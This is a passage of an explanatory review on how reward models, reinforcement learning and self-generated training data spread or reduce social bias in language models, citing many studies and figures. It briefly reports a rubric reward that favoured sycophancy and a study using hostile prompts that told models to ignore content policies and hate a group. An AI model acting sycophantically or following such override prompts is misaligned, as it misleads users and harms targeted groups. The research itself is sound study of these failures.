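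Avoiding stereotypes can also lead a reward model to score irrelevant text too highly. InternLM2-7B scored an irrelevant sentence above a sensible but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. This fell to 13% when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, so the wording of a test can matter as much as the model. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not train language models with these rewards. Their counts of pairs also don't show how large the score differences are, and the formula can't predict the effect of training without them.

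### Biased comparisons in a hiring task

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) traced bias from the comparisons to the finished model. They gave language models a description of a person and asked which of two jobs suited the person better. Women made up at least 90% of workers in one job and at most 10% in the other. Each description appeared once with a woman's name and once with a man's, so a model that ignored the name would match the stereotype half the time.

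The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model compared answers to 200 descriptions, each with both names, using the published principles that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. This gave 400 comparisons, of which 52% to 58% favoured the stereotypical job, depending on the language model.
2. The researchers reversed each of the other comparisons with probability q, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. If 55% were stereotypical at first, a q of 0.4 would raise the share to about 73%.
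3. They trained five ordinary reward models on the altered comparisons, and each picked the best answer to 2,000 new prompts.
4. They fine-tuned the language model on the chosen answers and tested it on people it had not encountered.

As q rose, the language models made substantially more stereotypical job recommendations. For people with women's names, they also became more likely to recommend films that women had rated more highly, and likewise for men, although none of the altered comparisons involved films. Because the researchers controlled q, the experiment shows that the biased comparisons caused the change.

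They repeated the procedure with a rubric-based reward, which is a weighted sum of separate scores:

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉

Each score s measures one kind of behaviour, such as overstating certainty, and training sets only the weights w. The 89 items came from a list of 329 that a Claude model drew up from Anthropic's principles. With this reward, the share of stereotypical recommendations hardly changed as q rose.

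The rubric had an item for treating people differently because of their demographic group, but it did not record which group benefited. The altered comparisons could change the item's weight, but could not directly teach the rubric-based reward model that women should be nurses. An ordinary reward model can learn that link because its input includes the name and the job. Results were similar when desirable behaviours could not receive negative weights, so the protection seems to come from the limited set of scores.

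Part of the difference may come from the training data, however. The rubric's weights depended on only 200 of the altered hiring comparisons, along with unaltered rankings from three other tasks, whereas the researchers fine-tuned the ordinary reward models on all 400 and nothing else. The language models also learned by imitating chosen answers, without reinforcement learning, which would have let them search for answers that exploit errors in the scores.

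A rubric also makes unwanted rewards easier to find. In the version based on Gemma's comparisons, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) had a positive weight, even though Anthropic's principles discourage it. The researchers could find and change that weight, which they could not do with the billions of weights in an ordinary reward model. People still have to decide which behaviours to list and which weights look wrong.

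### Whether a fixed check avoids the problem

An obvious response is to use verifiable rewards. A program that compares a number with a reference answer uses neither human raters nor a pretrained model. In mathematics, this largely keeps social bias out of the reward itself, because nobody's prejudices affect whether 12 is the correct answer.

A program can check few of the tasks where social bias matters most. It can test code or a calculation, but not whether a job reference is fair or advice is patronising. Developers may therefore use learned rewards for such tasks. DeepSeek, for example, added reward models trained on preference data when it developed R1 as the successor to R1-Zero.

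People also choose which problems to include in training, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, and that selection can be biased even if each problem is checked fairly.

The reference answer can also be a biased label. Software could easily check predictions of patients' medical costs, but using those predictions to choose patients for extra care would repeat the hospital program's mistake.

Even when the reference answer is correct, much of a model's output has no effect on the reward. Suppose a user asks for a program that manages a hospital's staff list, and the pretrained model gives the nurses in its sample data women's names 80% of the time. The tests pass whatever the names are, so answers with women's names get the same reward as answers with men's names. The factor e^(r/β) in the formula is therefore the same for both, and the best policy still uses women's names 80% of the time. The tests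 add no stereotype, but they also don't reward the model for dropping the one it learned in pretraining.

Performance gaps can also persist on tasks with a clear right answer. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) gave language models the same problems in mathematics, algorithms, logic and planning in Standard American English and in African American English. Every model family tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did worse on the African American English versions. GRPO's training signal would not reflect this gap, because GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same wording of a problem.

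Practice on problems in African American English could still narrow the gap, since correct answers earn a reward in that dialect too. Practice in Standard American English alone may help less. Elle measured how each text would change a model's weights during next-word prediction. The changes from two versions of the same problem, one in each dialect, were less similar than the changes from two unrelated texts in Standard American English. If the same holds in reinforcement learning, progress in one dialect will carry over poorly to the other.

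Developers could instead try to check for bias directly, by rewarding a model for treating two otherwise identical people alike. Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs of prompts for this purpose, differing only in race or gender. But equal treatment is not always right. A man and a woman should get the same advice on writing a cover letter, but not on screening for prostate cancer. The researchers therefore had to label each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer, and they acknowledge that people could dispute those labels.

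## Whether reinforcement learning removes the biases learned in pretraining

Most current language models first learn from human text in pretraining, where they pick up stereotypes, and then improve through reinforcement learning. A biased reward can strengthen those stereotypes or add new ones. Even a reward unrelated to social groups, such as one for correct maths answers, might change a stereotype, depending on the answers the model already gives and on what the rewarded answers have in common.

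### Why training reinforces only what the model produces

Reinforcement learning scores only what the model itself writes, so it cannot reward an answer the model never produces. The formula for the best policy has the same limit. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero, however large its reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes this as a limit of standard training.

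Language models give almost any text a probability above zero, so in practice the limit depends on the number of attempts. If an answer has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

R1-Zero's training used groups of 16 attempts. An answer with a probability of 10% would appear at least once in 81% of such groups, one with a probability of 1% in 15%, and one with a probability of 0.01% in 0.16%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that if no attempt succeeds, training has no successful reasoning to reinforce. An answer the model never tried can still become more likely, but only as a side effect of training on other answers, because all the model's answers depend on the same weights.

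This limit seldom prevents a model from becoming less stereotyped. A model that portrays most nurses as women still portrays some as men, so training could reinforce either. But the reward favours neither, as with the names in the hospital staff list, so in theory the shares of men and women stay the same.

### How one style takes over

In practice, training sometimes changes such shares. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small language models from scratch, so they knew exactly what data each model had been trained on. The data combined mathematical documents with collections of solved problems in recognisable styles. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code, each in its own format, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models on school maths problems using reinforcement learning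 with verifiable rewards.

A model with 150 million weights that had read all three collections soon wrote almost only in TinyGSM's style. The switch happened within one pass through the training problems, at the same time as the largest rise in accuracy. The most accurate style usually won, but there were exceptions:

- One model had read OpenMathInstruct1 four times. Before reinforcement learning, it used that style for 62% of its answers and TinyGSM's for 28%. It switched to TinyGSM's style, the rarer of the two.
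- Another had read OpenMathInstruct1 eight times. It began with similar shares, and its TinyGSM-style answers were more accurate, yet it switched to OpenMathInstruct1's style and ended up less accurate than the first model.
- A larger model, with 1 billion weights, came to prefer ordinary language after reading the same three collections that had led the small model to TinyGSM's style.

Reinforcement learning also changed details that don't affect whether an answer is correct. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM went from using two kinds of quotation mark for its code comments to using one. A stronger penalty for diverging from the starting model preserved some variety of style, with similar accuracy.

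*Echo Chamber* did not measure social bias, but the same process could increase or reduce it. Suppose a model answers half the time in a textbook style, in which 90% of nurses are women, and half the time in a forum style, in which 60% are, so that 75% of the nurses it describes are women. If training leads the model to use only the textbook style because that style gets more sums right, the share rises to 90%, whereas it falls to 60% if the forum style is more accurate. The reward doesn't depend on gender, so nobody could predict from the reward alone whether the share would rise or fall.

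Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, found a similar narrowing in OLMo 3. They made 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as a random popular butterfly, and repeated each one 30 times. The pretrained model gave the same answer more than 65% of the time for 17.8% of the requests. That share rose to 35.8% after fine-tuning on written examples and to 46.2% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It rose again to 51.5% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

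Most of the added preferences disappeared when the researchers put the same choice in an everyday setting, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Preferences that held in both settings rose only from 9.8% to 12.6% of requests over training, and the strongest ones usually matched the pretrained model's most common answer. A preference for one butterfly is harmless, but a model that narrowed its choice of a nurse's gender in the same way would almost always choose the gender it had previously chosen most of the time.

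### The dispute over new abilities

If reinforcement learning only selects among existing answers, it can change how often a model is right but not which problems it can solve. Researchers test this by giving the model many attempts at each problem and counting the problems it solves at least once. This invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters:

| | Before training | After training |
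|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average success with 1 attempt | 6% | 45% |
| Average success with 128 attempts | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for a user who asks once, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in several families of open models. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On a maths test called Minerva, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. When the researchers read the solutions to the hardest school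 problems that the models had solved, they found at least one valid line of reasoning from the original model for 24 of 25.

More recent work supports parts of this account. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary training can eliminate rare correct solutions while raising the average score. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how models represent arithmetic errors internally and found that training improved the final output without reshaping those representations.

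Other results from 2026 show that some abilities are new:

- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, including on a test that the training had not used. Losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains, so the total could fall even as the model learned something.
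- *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clearly present by the end.
- *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how better use of old skills can bring new problems within reach. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time, it succeeds in 0.6% of attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds in 35%.

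The last argument resolves much of the disagreement, since a model can solve a new problem without learning any new kind of step. The results of training also depend on the starting model. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models keep relying on what they learned first, so training mainly improves their performance on problems they already handle well. Training on hard problems can extend a model's abilities, but doing so for long makes it forget how to solve easier ones. This forgetting hides the gains on familiar subjects, but the model has less to forget on unfamiliar ones.

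Their simplest experiment resembles the problem of under-represented groups. They pretrained a network to recognise images from about ten classes, such as handwritten digits, some far more common than others. They then applied GRPO with a reward of 1 for the right class. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network took to learn the rare classes. Training that concentrated on rare classes helped at first, but the network later got worse at the common ones. If the same holds for accents or dialects, a fair reward could take a long time to close a performance gap that began in pretraining. This concern applies less to stereotyped associations, because a model can usually already produce the fairer answer.

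### How BBQ measures stereotypes

Many studies of bias in trained models use BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions that Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. It covers social bias in nine categories, including age, disability, religion and race, and in some combinations of them. Each question comes in an ambiguous version and a clear one.

In an item that Elle reproduces, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. The ambiguous version gives no evidence against either man, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The clear version adds that the Christian confessed to the police, so a model that still answers that the Muslim did it is following a stereotype instead of the evidence.

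Accuracy is the share of correct answers. The bias score measures which way the other answers lean. For ambiguous questions, *MASCRDM* (2026) gives it as:

bias = 100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2r − 1)

Here r is the share of stereotyped answers among those that name a group. For clear questions, the formula leaves out the factor (1 − accuracy). A score of 0 means stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers are equally common.

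Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous questions, 80 of them with "unknown". If 15 of the other answers follow the stereotype and 5 go against it, r (the stereotyped share of those 20) is 0.75 and the score is 10. Another model answers "unknown" 95 times and follows the stereotype in all five of its other answers, but its score is only 5. A model can therefore improve its score by answering "unknown" more often, even if its biases have not changed.

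### Models that imitate a reasoning model

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning*, tested two smaller variants of DeepSeek-R1 and ordinary chat models of the same size on BBQ. The variants were more accurate. On ambiguous questions, the Llama-based variant scored 90%, compared with 82% for the Llama chat model, and the Qwen-based variant scored 95%, compared with 93% for the Qwen chat model. The paper nevertheless concludes that reasoning often amplifies stereotypes.

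The paper's bias figures do not clearly support that conclusion. It defines the score for ambiguous questions as the share of non-stereotyped answers among those that name a group, so a higher score means less stereotyping. But it appears to treat higher scores as worse when it compares the models. Both variants scored 0.51, so by the paper's definition, stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers were almost equally common.

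The comparison is also weak evidence about reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made these variants by distillation, which means fine-tuning a smaller model on a larger model's answers, in this case R1's. R1 had gone through reinforcement learning, but the variants were only fine-tuned to imitate its answers. They also lacked the training that had turned the comparison models into chat assistants, which could also explain a change in bias.

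In October 2025, Luo, Maab and colleagues repeated the comparison with a clearer measure in *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation*. For ambiguous questions, the measure is the absolute value of the BBQ score. For clear questions, it is the difference in accuracy between questions whose correct answer fits the stereotype and those whose correct answer contradicts it. All figures are percentages, with the chat model first and the R1 variant second.

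| | Accuracy, ambiguous | Bias, ambiguous | Accuracy, clear | Bias, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion weights | 92.9 → 84.3 | 3.4 → 6.6 | 83.6 → 86.2 | 10.8 → 5.9 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 80.0 → 78.9 | 7.1 → 7.9 | 87.7 → 90.5 | 5.4 → 7.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 98.7 → 91.7 | 1.0 → 5.2 | 89.7 → 95.4 | 3.7 → 1.2 |

The variants were more likely to name somebody, which raised their accuracy when the text contained the answer and lowered it when it did not. On ambiguous questions, Luo and colleagues found the opposite change in accuracy from Wu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues tailored their prompts to each model, whereas Luo and colleagues asked every model to reason step by step under matched settings. Because the result reverses with the prompt, it is weak evidence about the effect of training.

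Luo and colleagues also switched off the reasoning in two R1 variants by inserting a sentence saying that the model had finished thinking. Average accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points and bias rose, so the reasoning helped overall, although it sometimes led to wrong answers. Three annotators examined 300 pieces of reasoning that had ended in wrong answers and found that 85% repeated a stereotype as a justification and 74% brought in irrelevant or invented information. The length of the reasoning was only weakly related to whether the answer was right.

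Reasoning can reduce bias on other tasks. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) reports that an overall fairness score for programs written by language models rose from 0.30 without reasoning to 0.51 with it, mainly because fewer programs contained any bias. These studies test the effect of reasoning before answering, which a model can learn by imitation as well as by reinforcement learning.

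### Before and after a reward for maths or code

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) included models that had themselves gone through reinforcement learning. They asked models whether they agreed with stereotyped statements, such as that rich people are smelly, and had another language model judge the answers. On neutral prompts, chat models gave stereotyped answers 4.91% of the time on average, compared with 14.40% for the reinforcement learning models. Kini and colleagues suggest that rewards for reasoning can amplify biased associations.

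Almost all of that 14.40% average comes from one small model, DeepScaleR, which scored 43.04%. The other two scored 0% and 0.16%. The chat models are also the wrong baseline for isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, because DeepScaleR and a larger model, DeepCoder, both started from distilled variants of R1. The study tested those variants too. The hostile prompts in this table told the model to ignore content policies, and some also told it to hate a particular group. The figures are percentages of stereotyped answers.

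| | Neutral prompt | Hostile prompt, group named | Hostile prompt, no group named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, 1.5 billion weights | 16.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| R1 variant, 1.5 billion | 39.0 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| DeepScaleR: the variant after training on maths | 43.0 | 19.7 | 22.8 |
| Chat model, 14 billion | 0.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 |
| R1 variant, 14 billion | 0.0 | 54.0 | 4.0 |
| DeepCoder: the variant after training on code | 0.2 | 57.0 | 5.6 |

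The R1 variant already showed most of the difference between DeepScaleR and the small chat model. Reinforcement learning then raised stereotyping by 4 points on neutral prompts and lowered it by 2 to 3 points on hostile ones. In DeepCoder, it barely changed stereotyping on neutral prompts and raised it by 2 to 3 points on hostile ones. These results suggest that rewards for maths and code neither remove stereotypes nor consistently strengthen them. But they come from only two pairs of models, and both starting models had already learned to imitate R1.

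Gadhia and colleagues made a similar comparison for gender and occupation using OLMo 3, whose base model wrote an unexpectedly large share of workers as women. They analysed 9,600 stories about people in 15 occupations, written from prompts that did not specify gender. The odds that a worker was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning on written examples, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If the base model wrote half the workers in an occupation as women, these odds would correspond to 70%, 73% and 76% women.

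The reinforcement learning stage added little. Its uncertainty range, from 2.14 to 4.62, lies within the range for DPO. The larger jump from the base model to the fine-tuned model may be partly due to the prompts, because the base model had to continue a first-person description while the later models received an instruction. The fine-tuning examples do not explain the jump, since they contained only 7.7% more female than male words and mostly associated the 15 occupations with men.

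Occupations remained stereotyped by gender. Across all stages, the odds that a secretary was a woman were 8.21 times the odds for an artist, while the odds for a carpenter were 0.006 times those for an artist. The overall share of women can therefore rise while these stereotypes remain.

### Human feedback and hidden prejudice

Training on human ratings should reduce prejudice more than rewarding correct maths answers does, because raters can mark down offensive answers. But raters see only a few answers at a time, so they can easily spot an insult but not a tendency to suggest worse jobs to one group, which shows up only across many answers.

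In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models statements in African American English and Standard American English and asked about the speakers without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them, or sentence them to death, in hypothetical trials. According to the summary in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), the models showed little prejudice when the prompt named a race but substantial prejudice when only the dialect hinted at it, particularly after training on human feedback. Such training can therefore hide a prejudice from the usual tests without removing it.

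Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *PNAS* in 2025. They adapted the Implicit Association Test to chatbots, asking the models to pair the names of groups with words related to topics such as science or crime. The eight models tested had gone through training meant to align them with human values and seemed unbiased on explicit tests, but they still produced stereotyped pairings for race, gender, religion and health. The study therefore shows that hidden associations can remain after such training, but not whether the training weakened or strengthened them.

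*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured implicit bias with and without reasoning. Reasoning greatly reduced bias in GPT and Claude models but made no significant difference in Gemini and Llama models. The mean reduction ranged from 0.001 for Llama to 0.408 for Claude. The bias in a finished model therefore depends partly on how much the model reasons before it answers.

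Later training can also reverse a bias. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* cites a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues in which chat models favoured female and Black job applicants and disadvantaged applicants with disabilities. The effects were much weaker in base models. Raters and developers may have paid more attention to some kinds of discrimination than to others. Elle found that even GPT-5.5 was less accurate in African American English, but this is a separate problem, because a model could close that gap and still match speakers of African American English with worse jobs.

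### When the reward measures bias

Reinforcement learning can reduce bias when the reward favours unbiased answers. In *FairReason*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three models, each on about 3,000 questions from BBQ or VLBiasBench, a similar test with pictures. They compared fine-tuning on the questions, imitation of a stronger model's reasoning, and the reinforcement learning method GRPO with a rule-based reward. GRPO gave the best results for all three models. It raised Qwen3-8B's score on ambiguous BBQ questions from 0.79 to 0.87, and the scores of two image-and-text models on VLBiasBench from 0.35 and 0.38 to 0.54.

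Here the reward favoured the fairer answer. Qwen3-8B already answered most ambiguous questions correctly, so training had many correct answers to reinforce.

The researchers also mixed bias questions with reasoning problems. With about one bias question to four reasoning problems, GRPO reduced stereotype scores by 10% and the model kept 88% of its original reasoning accuracy. A larger share of bias questions improved results on the bias tests by only a few more points and reduced reasoning ability much further.

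Pan and colleagues trained and tested the models on questions from the same two benchmarks, so the models may have learned the format. A model that has learned to say "unknown" in BBQ might still make most nurses women in its stories, or judge speakers by their dialect. The tests would have to include such tasks to show that the associations themselves had weakened. Human labels also helped to reduce bias in this experiment, because the correct answers in BBQ are labels written by people who decided what counts as a stereotype and when the evidence is sufficient.

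### The comparison still missing

None of these studies measures social bias in a base model before and after training it only by reinforcement learning, with a reward unrelated to bias. DeepScaleR and DeepCoder started from models trained to imitate R1, and OLMo 3's reinforcement learning stage came after fine-tuning and DPO. Imitation or preference training could have changed the stereotypes in all three before reinforcement learning began.

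Suitable models exist. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model and released versions trained on maths, code, instruction following, general chat and a mixture of these. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used them to study harmful requests. On a test called SORRY-Bench, these were the shares of unsafe answers:

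| Version of OLMo 3 | Unsafe answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 |
| Trained on maths | 35.1 |
| Trained on code | 25.7 |
| Trained on a mixture | 20.2 |
| Trained on instruction following | 10.3 |
| Trained on general chat | 55.7 |

The same base model became safer or less safe depending on its training, even though most of these rewards did not concern safety. The maths version was slightly safer than the base model on this test but slightly less safe on another, where 39.2% of its answers were unsafe, against 35.4% of the base model's. Social bias might also shift unexpectedly.

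Researchers could test the same six models on BBQ, the stories about workers and the dialect test. Base models often fail to follow instructions, so for BBQ, comparing the probabilities a model gives to the three answers would be better than asking it to choose one. They would also need a control version trained with random rewards. If bias changed as much in that version as in the one trained on maths, the training process would be the cause, not the reward for correct answers.

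## Whether data a model generates for itself is less biased

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it has written. Developers increasingly use model-written data at other stages too. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which a model generates its own training data, selects from it and learns from the result without continuous human supervision. Model-written text also enters training data by accident, when developers collect web pages written with a chatbot.

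Whether model-generated data avoids the social bias in human writing depends on how the data is selected or scored before training. A model may train on its unfiltered output, on the part that a judge or filter selects, or on games and puzzles scored by fixed rules.

### How copies drift

Suppose a model writes a set of texts, a new model trains on them and writes the next set, and so on. If each model copied the previous one perfectly, the last would be as biased as the first. Real copies differ from the original for two main reasons.

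When models train on data generated by earlier models, rare cases can disappear by chance. Researchers call this gradual loss model collapse. If 1% of a model's stories about nurses feature a man over 60, and the next model trains on 100 such stories, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none will feature one. Later models then have no examples to learn from. With 1,000 stories, the chance is only 0.004%, so common cases are fairly safe. The drift has no preferred direction, since the expected share in the next set is still 1%. If the loop ran forever with 100 stories a round, there would be a 99% chance that older male nurses would eventually disappear and a 1% chance that they would eventually appear in every story.

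The other reason is sharpening towards the likelier answer, which happens when a program writes at a temperature below 1. Suppose each generation multiplies the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.2, as sampling at a temperature of 0.83 would. After n generations, the log-odds are 1.2ⁿ times their starting value:

| Generation | Majority share, starting at 60% | Majority share, starting at 51% |
|---|---|---|
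| 0 | 60.0 | 51.0 |
| 1 | 61.9 | 51.2 |
| 5 | 73.3 | 52.5 |
| 10 | 92.5 | 56.2 |
| 20 | over 99.9 | 82.3 |

Larger samples do not prevent sharpening, and it always favours the majority, so the share of women rises among nurses and falls among engineers.

Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, tested repeated training on model output using logical expressions, because a program can check whether these are true. They trained a small language model on 10,000 true expressions and had it write 10,000 more. They trained a new model on that output and repeated the process for 50 generations. The share of true expressions fell by about 20% at first, but reached 100% by the sixth generation. Variety kept falling, and by the 39th generation the model wrote the same expression every time. When the researchers replaced only a tenth of the training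 data in each round, variety still fell by 68% over the 50 generations. Adding some fresh expressions slowed the decline but did not stop it.

The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which multiplies the log-odds by 1.25 at each choice, so this sharpening probably explains much of the loss. A developer who checked only whether the output was correct would have seen steady improvement.

### When feedback amplifies a bias

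Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when such a loop stays stable. In their set-up, a developer adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model in every round, then retrains on everything collected so far. Suppose a newly trained model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than δ, and that more data does not make this error larger. Then the model's bias never differs from that of the original human data by more than:

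δ × (m + k)/m

If each round has 1,000 human labels and 4,000 model labels, and δ is 2 percentage points, the limit is 10 percentage points no matter how many rounds follow. The loop is therefore safest when the model reproduces the proportions in its data and people keep supplying new examples.

Taori and Hashimoto tested this on three tasks, with the model supplying 80% of the new examples:

- They trained an image classifier on pictures of which half showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 points.
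- Another model labelled people in pictures of activities such as cooking. In activities where about 70% of the human labels were female, the first model already chose "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, it did so 97% of the time. In activities with a male majority, the share of men also rose.
- GPT-2 completed sentences from the web. When it sampled its words, the average number of quotation marks per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the likeliest text instead, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7.

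In the second task, 20 of the 27 points of added bias came from the first model, which had trained only on human labels, and the loop added the other seven. A loop can also reduce a bias if the model errs toward less of it. About 23% of the original web sentences were toxic. GPT-2 wrote a smaller share of toxic sentences when it searched for the most likely text, and that share fell from about 14.5% to 11.5% over the 13 rounds.

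More can go wrong when a model generates the pictures as well as the labels. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained image generators and classifiers in chains, with each generator learning from the previous generator's pictures and each classifier from the previous classifier's labels. On celebrity faces, one gender eventually vanished from the pictures. On coloured digits, where colour stood for a social group, the outcome was hard to predict. One chain came to draw shapes like an 8, which happened to belong to the favoured category. These chains used no real data after the first generation, which is an extreme case. Mixing in an equal amount of real data greatly slowed the collapse.

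### Bias that grows before quality falls

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether bias grows before a model breaks down, which would give developers less warning. They further trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers for each of 28 occupations. The model then wrote new biographies, either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real one or by imitating three examples. In the "recursive" runs, the same model kept training on each new set. In the "restarted" runs, training began again from an earlier model each time.

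The researchers measured bias by having the model choose between a person's real occupation and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. The gap summarises how much the model's accuracy differed between men and women across occupations. MMLU is a general knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%.

| | Gap, round 1 | Gap, round 5 | MMLU, round 1 (%) | MMLU, round 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
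| Recursive, continued biographies | 15.8 | 19.4 | 42.0 | 32.1 |
| Recursive, imitated examples | 16.4 | 13.5 | 40.6 | 24.6 |
| Restarted, continued biographies | 17.5 | 17.9 | 42.2 | 39.1 |
| Restarted, imitated examples | 16.4 | 18.9 | 41.5 | 37.3 |

Before any training on its own text, the model had a gap of 13.2 and an MMLU score of 42.1%. After one round, the gap had risen in all four runs, even those where people had written nearly half of each biography, while MMLU had fallen by at most 1.6 points. In the recursive run with imitated examples, the gap later shrank almost to its starting value, but by then the model's MMLU score was no better than guessing, so the smaller gap was hardly an improvement in fairness.

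The figures also fluctuate. In one restarted run, the gap fell from 17.4 to 14.2 between the second and third rounds and then rose to 18.3. The early rise is suggestive, but these fluctuations make its size uncertain, and the experiment covers only one small model. Perplexity, the usual measure of pretraining progress, would have been falsely reassuring. It improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the first run, but the researchers measured it on each round's own training text, which was becoming more predictable.

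In *Bias Amplification* (2025), Ze Wang and colleagues similarly reported that the political slant of GPT-2's writing grew over successive rounds of training on its own text, even when they controlled the general loss of quality.

### Output that a judge selects

People often choose which output is kept. The image service Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures for each request, and users pick the one they want enlarged. JourneyDB, a public training dataset, contains only the enlarged pictures.

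Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed what happens when each new model trains on such choices. The model produces K candidates, and the user picks candidate x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r is a reward that stands for the user's taste. If K is very large, the next model's probabilities are:

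p_next(x) = p(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r)

After t rounds, selection has multiplied the original probability by e^(t × r(x)) and rescaled it. This is the formula for the best policy under a reward model, with β equal to 1/t. Repeated selection therefore has the same effect as reinforcement learning with a penalty that weakens each round, even without a reward model. In the earlier example of stories about engineers, a reward difference of 0.1 and a β of 0.05 turned an even split into 88% men. Twenty rounds of selection by users with the same slight preference would produce the same split.

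Ferbach and colleagues also proved that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least:

(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / e^r*

Here r* is the highest reward any output can get. The average keeps rising until the variance reaches zero, when the judge gives every output the same reward.

At that point, only the top-scoring outputs remain, in their original proportions. Suppose 60% of a model's pictures of engineers show men, but 90% of the top-scoring ones do, because the model draws men more sharply. If a judge selects only for sharpness, 90% of the remaining pictures will show men. The researchers found a similar effect with ten kinds of object, such as planes and cats. They selected pictures by how confident a classifier was, regardless of which object it identified, and each kind's share of the pictures became more and more unequal.

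When real pictures made up two-thirds of the training data, the shares stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose. The shares were stable because choosing between two candidates can at most double an output's share in one round. With this mixture, no output can therefore become more than twice as common as it is in the real data.

### When human curation backfires

Users' tastes can also change with what they see. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, simulated users whose preferences drift towards the model's output. When these users initially preferred planes, the share of planes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. When real pictures made up 90% of the training data, the shares stayed close to equal in both cases.

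*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) proves by example that even well-meant selection can do harm when models train on each other's output. In the example, a caption writer and an image generator train this way, and users care about only the first of two caption features. More selection by users pushes the first feature up by 1 and the second down by 1. The captions change the pictures, which in turn change the captions. Once this exchange has settled, the downward push on the second feature has lowered the first by 1.5. The first feature therefore falls by 0.5 overall, so more selection leaves users less satisfied.

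Zhang and colleagues then trained two image generators, one for users who like warm colours and one for users who like cool colours. Adding selected pictures to the first model's training data raised its users' reward as long as no more than 30% of its generated data came from the other model. In the setting with the largest share from the other model, the same addition lowered the reward. The experiment used a formula based on hue in place of real users, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. A company that selects for balanced pictures could similarly end up with less balanced ones if much of its data comes from models whose users prefer stereotyped pictures.

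### Self-play and KataGo's blind spot

Scoring by fixed rules keeps a judge's taste out of the results. The rules of Go decide the winner in the same way however many games a program has played against itself, so errors in the score cannot build up. But the program still learns only from the positions its own games reach.

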